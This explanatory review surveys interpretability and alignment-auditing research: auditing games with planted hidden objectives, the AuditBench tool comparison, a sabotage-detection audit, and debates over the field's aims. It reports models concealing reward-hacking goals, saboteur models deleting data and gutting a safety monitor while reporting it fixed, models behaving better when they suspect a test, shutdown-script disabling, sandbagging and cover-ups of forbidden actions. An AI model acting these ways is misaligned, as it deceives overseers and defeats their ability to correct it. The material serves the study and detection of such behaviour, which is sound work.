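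A benchmark also needs tasks that weren't used to train the SAE or choose its features. New cities in RAVEL and new jailbreaks in Smith and colleagues' experiment meet this requirement. Jørgensen and Hansen partly met it by adjusting their method on one layer and seven forums, then testing it on another layer and four more forums as well.

Nearly all these tests give every method the name of the concept and often labelled examples of it. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, this favours probes and difference in means, which need labelled examples. An SAE finds features without being told what to look for, so the fairest test of this strength would be a problem that nobody has described in advance. The test would still need to compare SAEs with simple methods, such as searching the model's outputs or training data for anything unusual.

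## Do interpretability tools help auditors find hidden behaviour?

Interpretability tools sometimes help auditors find a behaviour that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. But in the largest comparison so far, better ways of prompting the model helped more. In a test on behaviours that nobody had planted, the tools gave no measurable help.

Most of the evidence comes from auditing games. One team trains an unwanted behaviour into a model, and a second team, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, tries to find it. The first team knows the right answer, so it can mark the result. To measure how useful a tool is, researchers run the game with and without it:

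uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

Finding hidden behaviour is a harder test than most feature benchmarks, which give every method the name of the concept it should look for. A tool gets no credit for anything auditors could have learned by talking to the model, and its output has to be clear enough to act on.

### From human teams to agents

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue and conceal a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get high scores instead of doing what the developers want. Four human teams then audited the model with different techniques, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Four attempts are too few to tell which technique helped, because teams also vary in skill and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer.

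Agents avoid this problem because researchers can start any number of copies from the same state. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an agent play the same game. It could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess.

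A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents often settled on an early hypothesis and stuck to it. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%. If the runs were independent and the right answer were always recognisable, four runs would be enough for this:

1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43

If runs failed independently, at least one in ten would succeed 75% of the time. The actual success rate was lower, so either the agents tended to fail in the same way or the combining agent sometimes missed the right answer among the wrong ones.

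Bricken and colleagues report that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning the auditing game. This is one of the better results for interpretability, but it comes from a single planted objective, and the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent. Few outside auditors could search a company's training data.

Two other agents from the same project studied only how models behave. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person still had to read the many transcripts it flagged.

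### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of models so that results would not depend on one objective. They gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B the role of a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and trained each copy to have one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours show up often, such as flattering the user, and others only in certain circumstances, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

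The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In one version, the model learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, it learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. The resulting models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder training used rewritten answers that did not reveal it. The stricter training, called KTO, also penalised the original answers that did. The 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of training against disclosure produced 56 models.

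The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, so each figure below comes from 896 runs.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
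| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first few words of the model's answer. In their basic form, they gave success rates of about 35%, no better than chat alone. They helped only in a "scaffolded" form, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts and the tool ran them all at once.

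Five tools used the model's internals: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles, and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| Planted with | Training against confession | Average change from using an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | milder | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | milder | less than 1 point |
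| Documents | stricter | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | stricter | −3.8 points |

Over all 56 models, these changes nearly cancel out. Steering the model towards honesty caused much of the harm, lowering the success rate by 13 points. Judging by these figures, the other four tools averaged about three points above chat alone, compared with gains of 16 to 22 points for the scaffolded tools.

Scaffolded text completion, the best tool, seems to work much less well on conversation-trained models than on document-trained ones. It succeeded 87% of the time on document-trained models with the milder training against confession and 83% with the stricter training. Its overall rate was 58%, which implies only about 31% on conversation-trained models. This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour will write similar documents when asked to continue a text. On the hardest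 models, which had conversation training and the stricter training against confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

Sparse autoencoders made a clear difference in one case. With chat alone, the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it noticed features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the bias in eight runs. But it found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles, 15 with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with text completion. This model was also one of the 12 the researchers had used to tune their tools.

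For another model, which gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, no internal tool helped. With scaffolded user sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. It succeeded because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

### Weak tools or weak agents?

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, partly because the agent used the tool badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the agent never tried it. In one audit, the model's planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed a relevant feature, for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

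Tools can also mislead auditors. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own. They found the planted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for agents that only chatted with the model.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to internal tools. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle read activations from 50 fixed, general prompts, while the scaffolded tools could write new prompts to follow up a hint from the agent. A behaviour that appears only when the user works at Anthropic may not show up in the activations on a general prompt. A fairer test would let the agent choose the prompts for the internal tools too.

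Sometimes the tool itself fails to report information that is present in the model. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), researchers trained oracles on activations from a model with a secret word, and some of the oracles learned not to report the word. This probably doesn't explain the results in *AuditBench*, which used general-purpose oracles, but it means that an oracle's failure to report hidden behaviour is poor evidence that the model has none.

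### How far conversation can go

Many planted behaviours are easy to find by conversation, which leaves little for other tools to add. Using chat alone, the agent in *AuditBench* reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to bond with the user.

Anthropic's own audits of new models also depend heavily on conversation. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested these audits on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had been trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and two had not. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each audit, and a researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

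The researcher classified all five correctly. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the monitor was fixed.

The agent's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had correctly flagged most of the incriminating transcripts, but averaging their scores with thousands of others hid them. A person could still find them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. For this audit, a better way to summarise transcripts would have helped more than access to the model's activations.

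The test was fairly easy because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to avoid detection. Conversation works less well for detecting deliberate underperformance, since a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests. Internal tools could help more with this kind of behaviour than with flattery.

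### Behaviours that nobody planted

Barez and colleagues write in their survey of the field that current mechanistic tools, including activation oracles, do not give interpretability agents clear gains. They cite *Would this change your answer?* (2026), in which Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested the tools on unexpected behaviours of ordinary models.

Karvonen and colleagues first had an agent find these behaviours and look for their causes by editing prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing this function:

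randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

The call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30. Gemma evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if the change was at most 15 points. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

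None of the tools improved the predictions. The researchers measured how often the agent gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all settings, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor made no difference. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success. The weak results in *AuditBench* are therefore not entirely due to a small model like Haiku 4.5 using the tools badly.

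The tools did affect individual answers. Sometimes they helped by revealing that the model had memorised something, but about as often they missed the relevant information or misled the agent. Their output usually mentioned both the concept that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected the two. Among claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6%. An activation contains what the model represents at one point, but the connection between cause and effect may lie in the weights or the circuit.

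This also helps to explain why the same tools do well in some auditing games. If researchers have trained a model to keep a secret word, an auditor can look at which concepts are active just before the model answers and pick out one unrelated to the prompt. This method doesn't work for Gemma's mistake, because the cause was in the prompt and the auditor needs to know which part caused it.

The survey's conclusion covers more than this experiment tested. Karvonen and colleagues let the agent only read activations, because steering or patching the model would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. Their test therefore excludes interventions, which circuit researchers regard as their strongest evidence. Some of the results may also be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how much a perfect tool for reading activations could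 have improved the predictions. And the agent had to judge a specific proposed cause, whereas an auditor often doesn't know what to look for.

Supporters argue that these tools are most useful for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of an odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. The researchers described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 without giving the cause, and asked for five guesses. For every case, each model named the published cause in its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

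This is a useful control, but one of the cases was about planning ahead in poetry. Researchers had already found this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the models may have known about it. The tools did not help in the prediction experiment, which roughly measured whether they could save time by showing which of three plausible guesses to test first.

### How realistic is a planted behaviour?

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model briefly on a narrow set of examples. This can leave traces that make the behaviour easier to find. To detect them, an auditor runs the original and the altered model on thousands of unrelated passages, averages the difference between their activations at the first few tokens, and translates the result into words. If the words describe the planted behaviour, the auditor could discover it without seeing the model misbehave. A fault that arises during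 months of training on varied data would probably be more spread out, and the auditor might not have an otherwise identical model without the fault to compare it with.

Narrow training can also damage the model, which may make the behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined two public sets of altered models. In one, called Pando, each model follows a hidden rule when it answers yes-or-no questions such as whether to buy a car. Pando's developers had trained the models to give one-word answers, and when Wang, Bau and Wallace asked one model to explain its decision, it gave no reasons. An auditor would learn nothing from asking this model for an explanation, but only because the training had damaged its ability to talk.

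Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of these models with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The new models stayed closer to the original in conversation and reasoning. The logit lens tended to become more useful for the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In the second set, 19 versions of a one-billion-parameter model, the lens's performance had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. These are correlations, so the training method may have affected both the lens's performance and the models' general abilities. Still, a tool can look weak because the test model has lost some of its general abilities.

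Their remedy is to average the weights of the altered model with those of the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights

With q = 1, the planted behaviour is at full strength, and so is any damage to the model's normal abilities. Lowering q brings the model closer to normal but also weakens the behaviour, so researchers have to find a value that preserves enough of the behaviour and the abilities. They tried this on medical models with planted biases, such as a tendency to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis. This is a more realistic test than a secret word, because a medical model could plausibly pick up such a bias from its training data. An auditing agent's success again varied with how well the altered models had kept their normal abilities.

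Resemblance to the original model is only part of realism, because planting a bias may do little damage to the model even if the bias doesn't work inside it as a naturally learned one would. The behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues collected are natural, but researchers can find their causes by editing the prompt. Auditors most need internal tools for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Neither kind of benchmark directly measures success on those questions.

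## Should the field pursue these three directions at all?

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain whole models and towards safety problems they can work on now. Most people in this dispute want automation and methods that work on large models. They disagree about whether anyone needs a complete explanation of a model, and about how to tell real progress from merely plausible explanations in the meantime.

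### Tools instead of case studies

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued in the twelve-part *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) that hand-made case studies do not add up to useful tools. Casper wanted tools that run automatically, take little effort to use and have proved themselves on problems that matter to engineers. A tool could do this in three ways:

- by predicting how a model will handle unusual inputs, for example by finding a trojan, a hidden trigger that someone has planted
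- by guiding edits that change what the model does
- by letting engineers replace the model with a simpler program that does the same job.

Auditing games are close to the first test and RAVEL to the second, but nobody has come near the third for a frontier model.

Casper thought that producing a hypothesis about a network, ideally as a program that computes what the network computes, was harder than checking whether the network fits it. Casper even argued that automating the work of generating hypotheses was the only mechanistic work AI safety researchers should prioritise. Later evidence points partly the other way, since the agents that Khan and colleagues studied were better at writing hypotheses than at testing them. However, those hypotheses were in words, which leave more room for vagueness than a program does.

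One reply to Casper is that full automation is too strict a requirement, because human ideas are so useful. On this view, it is enough if human labour grows much more slowly than the network, for example with the logarithm of its size. The table shows how much difference this makes when a network grows from 100 million parameters to a trillion.

| If labour grows in proportion to | Labour needed for the larger network |
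|---|---|
| number of parameters, n | 10,000 times as much |
| √n | 100 times as much |
| log n | 1.5 times as much |
| nothing (constant) | the same |

Only the last two rows would satisfy the people who make this argument. Feature labelling comes fairly close, since people set the system up once and can estimate its average error from a sample of fixed size. Attribution graphs do not come close, because larger dictionaries leave people more features to group by hand. In the talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Yonatan Belinkov made much the same complaint as Casper, saying that interpretability had so far dealt with simple tasks and small models and took a lot of work.

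Casper also doubted that explanation was the best defence against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model might misbehave only when its input contains something that developers cannot produce in a test, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. But the parts of the network that carry out the misbehaviour would still be there. In latent adversarial training, developers disturb the model's activations to bring the behaviour out, then train the model not to do it. They do not have to find or understand the circuit. However, they need to know what kind of behaviour to train against, and they do not learn whether the model had been hiding anything.

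### The case against the whole programme

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, goes much further than Casper. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he and Laura Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions and cannot be understood part by part. They point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that studying single components explains little. They would instead study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, much as meteorologists predict the weather without following molecules.

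The weather comparison is weaker than it looks. Forecasters can ignore molecules because they have reliable equations for pressure, temperature and wind, and nobody has such equations for language models. Looking for higher-level laws is reasonable, but they may not exist.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's second argument is that an advanced model is probably too large to compress into an explanation a person can understand. The model's weights take up terabytes, and a paragraph that a person can hold in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they say, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. A short explanation will also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

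This is a strong argument against a short explanation of an entire model. But engineers can debug a program too long for anyone to remember, because they read only the parts relevant to the fault. Researchers could search a long explanation of a model in the same way, though it would be hard to know which parts they could safely skip, since a rare exception could be anywhere in the network.

The third argument is that the field has achieved little. Hendrycks and Hiscott call its returns "roughly nonexistent" and cite the shifting labels for BERT's neurons, the partial circuit in Chinchilla and Google DeepMind's results with sparse autoencoders. They also discuss saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. A 2020 paper found that the maps hardly changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values, so they could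 not have shown much of what the network had learned.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers this kind of charge with examples of interpretability leading to better models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of attributing a network's decisions to find a classifier that set a record on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to transformers. These advances made models more capable, but not obviously safer. Casper, who judges safety work by how much it improves safety relative to capabilities, might count some of them against the field.

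### Google DeepMind's simpler aims

Better evidence of returns for safety comes from researchers who no longer expected to explain networks completely. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks fully because progress had been disappointing. The reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away, and interventions were hard to interpret when models compensated for removed parts, as GPT-2 Small does with its backup heads. The behaviours the team most wanted to understand now involved large models taking many actions and reasoning at length, and most existing methods handled these poorly.

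Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. It had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had calculated the direction from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nobody had a detailed account of how the model recognised tests.

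Nanda and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the result, though they do not think it is correct. The direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it may have changed the model's behaviour directly. Researchers have to check for this.

Nanda and colleagues want each project to have a "North Star", meaning a stepping stone towards safe advanced AI, and a proxy task that gives measurable feedback on today's models. If the North Star is to find the hidden goals of future models, the proxy task could be an auditing game. The researchers should first try the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning and training a probe, and develop a new method only if these fail.

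The team followed this advice when it studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The model was solving maths problems and had learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation without examining its activations.

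This is a good argument against using complicated methods out of habit, but the explanation covers only one model. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Nanda and colleagues could only speculate about why, because they had no access to those models' internals. The method also works only if the model writes down what drives its behaviour.

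Hendrycks commented on the post that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. But the team does not fully agree with him. It still considers reverse engineering a reasonable bet for some researchers and would welcome even a very complicated method that beat the simple ones on a proxy task.

### Why aim for full understanding?

Four days later, Leo Gao (2025) defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao had led OpenAI's work on transformers with few connections but was giving a personal opinion. Gao's first reason is that the benefits of understanding come all at once. A programmer who debugs by printing values learns a little from each attempt and may be misled, but one who watches the program run in a debugger can discover several wrong assumptions together. An explanation of a model's internals would help in the same way when the model's behaviour fits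 several hypotheses, such as that it is honest or that it is scheming.

The second reason is that future AI will probably differ a lot from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working. Gao compares working without that knowledge to changing a program's settings at random until a fault goes away.

Gao also thinks the ambitious approach is making progress. The indirect object circuit contains 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. In OpenAI's models with few connections, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The next goal could be a fully interpretable model as good as GPT-1. Researchers might learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Gao concedes that the comparison is awkward, because OpenAI trained new models to be simple while Wang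 and colleagues explained an existing one. Even in the new models, neurons picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits.

The most probing objection came from a reader who asked what "full understanding" would mean. If it means that a person can answer any question about a model, that person would have to know as much detail as the model contains. Allowing a long time for each question doesn't solve the problem, because being certain of an answer requires proof that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network makes it wrong. If a well-supported answer is enough, the aim is not very different from Google DeepMind's. The reader still wanted people to pursue much of this research, partly because it seemed more likely to carry over to different kinds of AI.

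Another reader gave what may be a better reason for the ambitious approach. Suppose a company keeps adjusting a model's training until its deception probe stops raising alarms. The model might have become honest, or its deception might have taken a form the probe can't detect. Every method that gives developers a signal to act on has this problem. If developers understood what caused the deception, they could fix that and rely less on the probe.

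The central disagreement is whether researchers will reach that understanding in time. The reader who made this argument hopes that they will have more than a few years, or that AI systems will do much of the research. Goodfire is more confident, and writes in *On optimism for interpretability* that researchers can build the tools for intentionally designed AI systems. Nanda and colleagues think advanced AI is likely enough to arrive within two to five years that they prefer research that would be useful by then.

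### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, has a different ambitious aim. It wants to define "explanation" mathematically, so that a computer could find and check explanations even if they were too long for any person to read. This would largely avoid Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection about size.

ARC calls these explanations heuristic arguments. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be wrong. It begins by treating quantities as unrelated, then corrects the estimate for each relationship that it identifies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model does something disastrous only if three internal conditions hold at once, and that each holds on one prompt in 1,000. If the conditions are unrelated, the probability of disaster is

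0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁹

Now suppose that an argument shows that the first two conditions share a cause, so that when the first holds, the second holds half the time. The estimate becomes

0.001 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

For a model that answers a billion prompts a day, this is the difference between one disaster a day and 500. A developer who tested 100,000 prompts would probably see no disaster in either case. An explanation that gave reliable estimates of this kind would do something testing cannot, and researchers could score it without judging whether it sounded right.

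Heuristic arguments are hard to apply to trained networks because the networks' parts are related in so many ways. The reader who questioned Gao's aim had once been more hopeful about these arguments, but thought that self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer made them hard to use in practice. ARC is still working at a very small scale. In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of "uninterpreted" networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each.

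### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team had been the best-known supporter of complete explanations. In *Interpretability Dreams*, its leader, Olah (2023), described a plan to lay the foundations first and deal with scale afterwards. Olah wrote that the team was concentrating on superposition because the field's other goals depended on it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He also hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

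It will be hard to tell whether the 2027 goal has been met, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems and so nobody can say how many would count as "most". In tests with planted problems, tools that read a model's internals have so far added little on average to what auditors can find by talking to the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the comparison with MRI instead supports the high-level tools they recommend, because a scan shows which areas of the brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron.

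Lindsey (3 December 2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had substantially changed its priorities over the past year. The team used to aim to break models into interpretable parts and describe how those parts work together. It now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models represent and how they reason at several levels of detail.

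One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers who read only the text may therefore miss more of what a model is doing. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring methods could degrade as AI develops.

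Anthropic also needs to explain misbehaviour that has already happened. Its models and those of other companies have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In such cases, it matters whether the model knew its target was real or believed it was in an exercise, because the same actions could need different corrections depending on the reason for them. Lindsey considers this a natural question for interpretability, along with how training will shape the behaviour of future models.

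These reasons support working on a model's internals, but they also show a weakness in Google DeepMind's advice. Nanda and colleagues solved the shutdown case by reading Gemini's reasoning. If models write down less of their reasoning, the simplest method will fail more often, and investigators will need others that already work.

It is uncertain whether Anthropic has such methods. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found cases before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They confirmed their findings with other methods. In an auditing game, agents with these autoencoders also did better than agents without them, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit when agents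 had to predict which change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. The tools may detect that a model suspects a test but do poorly at showing why, which would make them more useful for monitoring than for finding causes.

### Do benchmarks fix the goals too early?

Many of these researchers want to measure progress on tasks, which raises the question of whether a young science can know which tasks to choose. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to Google DeepMind's reasoning in the comments on its post. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before working them out. If they had considered only plans that would prove useful within ten years, they might have worked on something else. Ngo sees AI itself as an example of what can go wrong. In the field's early decades, researchers tried to understand thinking,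 but with deep learning they set that question aside and worked on raising scores. Scores rose, but interpretability researchers now have to explain the resulting systems after the fact.

Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Historical examples also favour Ngo's side of the argument because people remember Newton and forget those whose curiosity led nowhere. Nanda and colleagues say that finding out which ideas are great is harder than persevering with them. They accept that some researchers should explore freely, but think that too many already do.

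A project by Jack Lindsey's team provides more direct evidence that researchers can set goals too early. It began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chat model plays. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal, then noticed that the direction along which activations varied most seemed to represent this character. This gave them their first task, which was to test whether holding the model to this direction would make it harder to manipulate. They might never have found the direction if they had needed to name a task at the start.

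The audit of Sonnet 4.5 is an even better example of researchers having to explore to learn what they should measure. Several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but some of them did not bring out the hidden misbehaviour. A benchmark that counted mentions of testing would have given them all a perfect score. Searching for the direction that produced the most misbehaviour would have been worse, because that direction might simply have made the model malicious.

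Not every group can work this way. Lindsey's team had five people, good judgement and early access to new frontier models, where almost any exploration could turn up something new. Nanda and colleagues advise others to explore for about two weeks before looking for an objective test of their findings. They report that, without such a test, their own team spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The scores went up, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The team learned far more by trying autoencoders on tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where simpler methods could beat them.

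Both sides can cite this story. The team's measure of progress led them in the wrong direction for months, as Ngo might have expected, but a second measure then revealed the mistake. Practical tasks can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every lie that a model plans more carefully.

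*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the stronger claim that scores for usefulness will crowd out understanding. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, which can help an auditor even though nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which statement. The tool may also describe thoughts that the model never had. This is a fair criticism of the tool, but benchmarks can reveal such faults, as Karvonen and colleagues' experiment did. Nanda and colleagues suggest similar tests of understanding, such as finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a behaviour.

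A single leaderboard for the whole field would be harder to defend. Casper holds up ImageNet as an example to follow, because progress on it came from combining many techniques, and a shared score makes such combinations easy to compare. But ImageNet's builders knew what was in each picture, and interpretability researchers generally lack such known answers for real models. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a method's score on a known circuit poorly predicted its results on real models, so a leaderboard based on known circuits might well lead researchers to choose the wrong methods.

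Another commenter on Google DeepMind's post quoted the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who held that a paradigm wins acceptance by solving a few problems that researchers already see as urgent. Interpretability researchers do not yet agree on which problems are urgent. Gao would measure how much of a model's computation an explanation accounts for, while Nanda and colleagues would measure what people can do with the explanation. A benchmark cannot settle that disagreement, and an official one could make it harder to see.

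Still, the danger of persuasive but wrong explanations is much better documented than the danger of early benchmarks. Researchers have published convincing accounts of circuits that later failed stricter tests, and the field used a neuron that responds to both cats and cars as evidence for years before Cammarata reinterpreted it. Examples of benchmarks preventing a discovery are harder to find, because a prevented discovery leaves no record. It seems sensible to let researchers explore without a score but expect them to pass a test, which they may choose late, before others rely on their results.

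Researchers also need a reason to choose strict measures. According to Gao, every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has thought of, so people use weaker ones. A team that adopts a slightly stricter measure may do better work than its predecessors yet get a result that looks no more impressive. Gao proposes that the field give much more credit for rigour.
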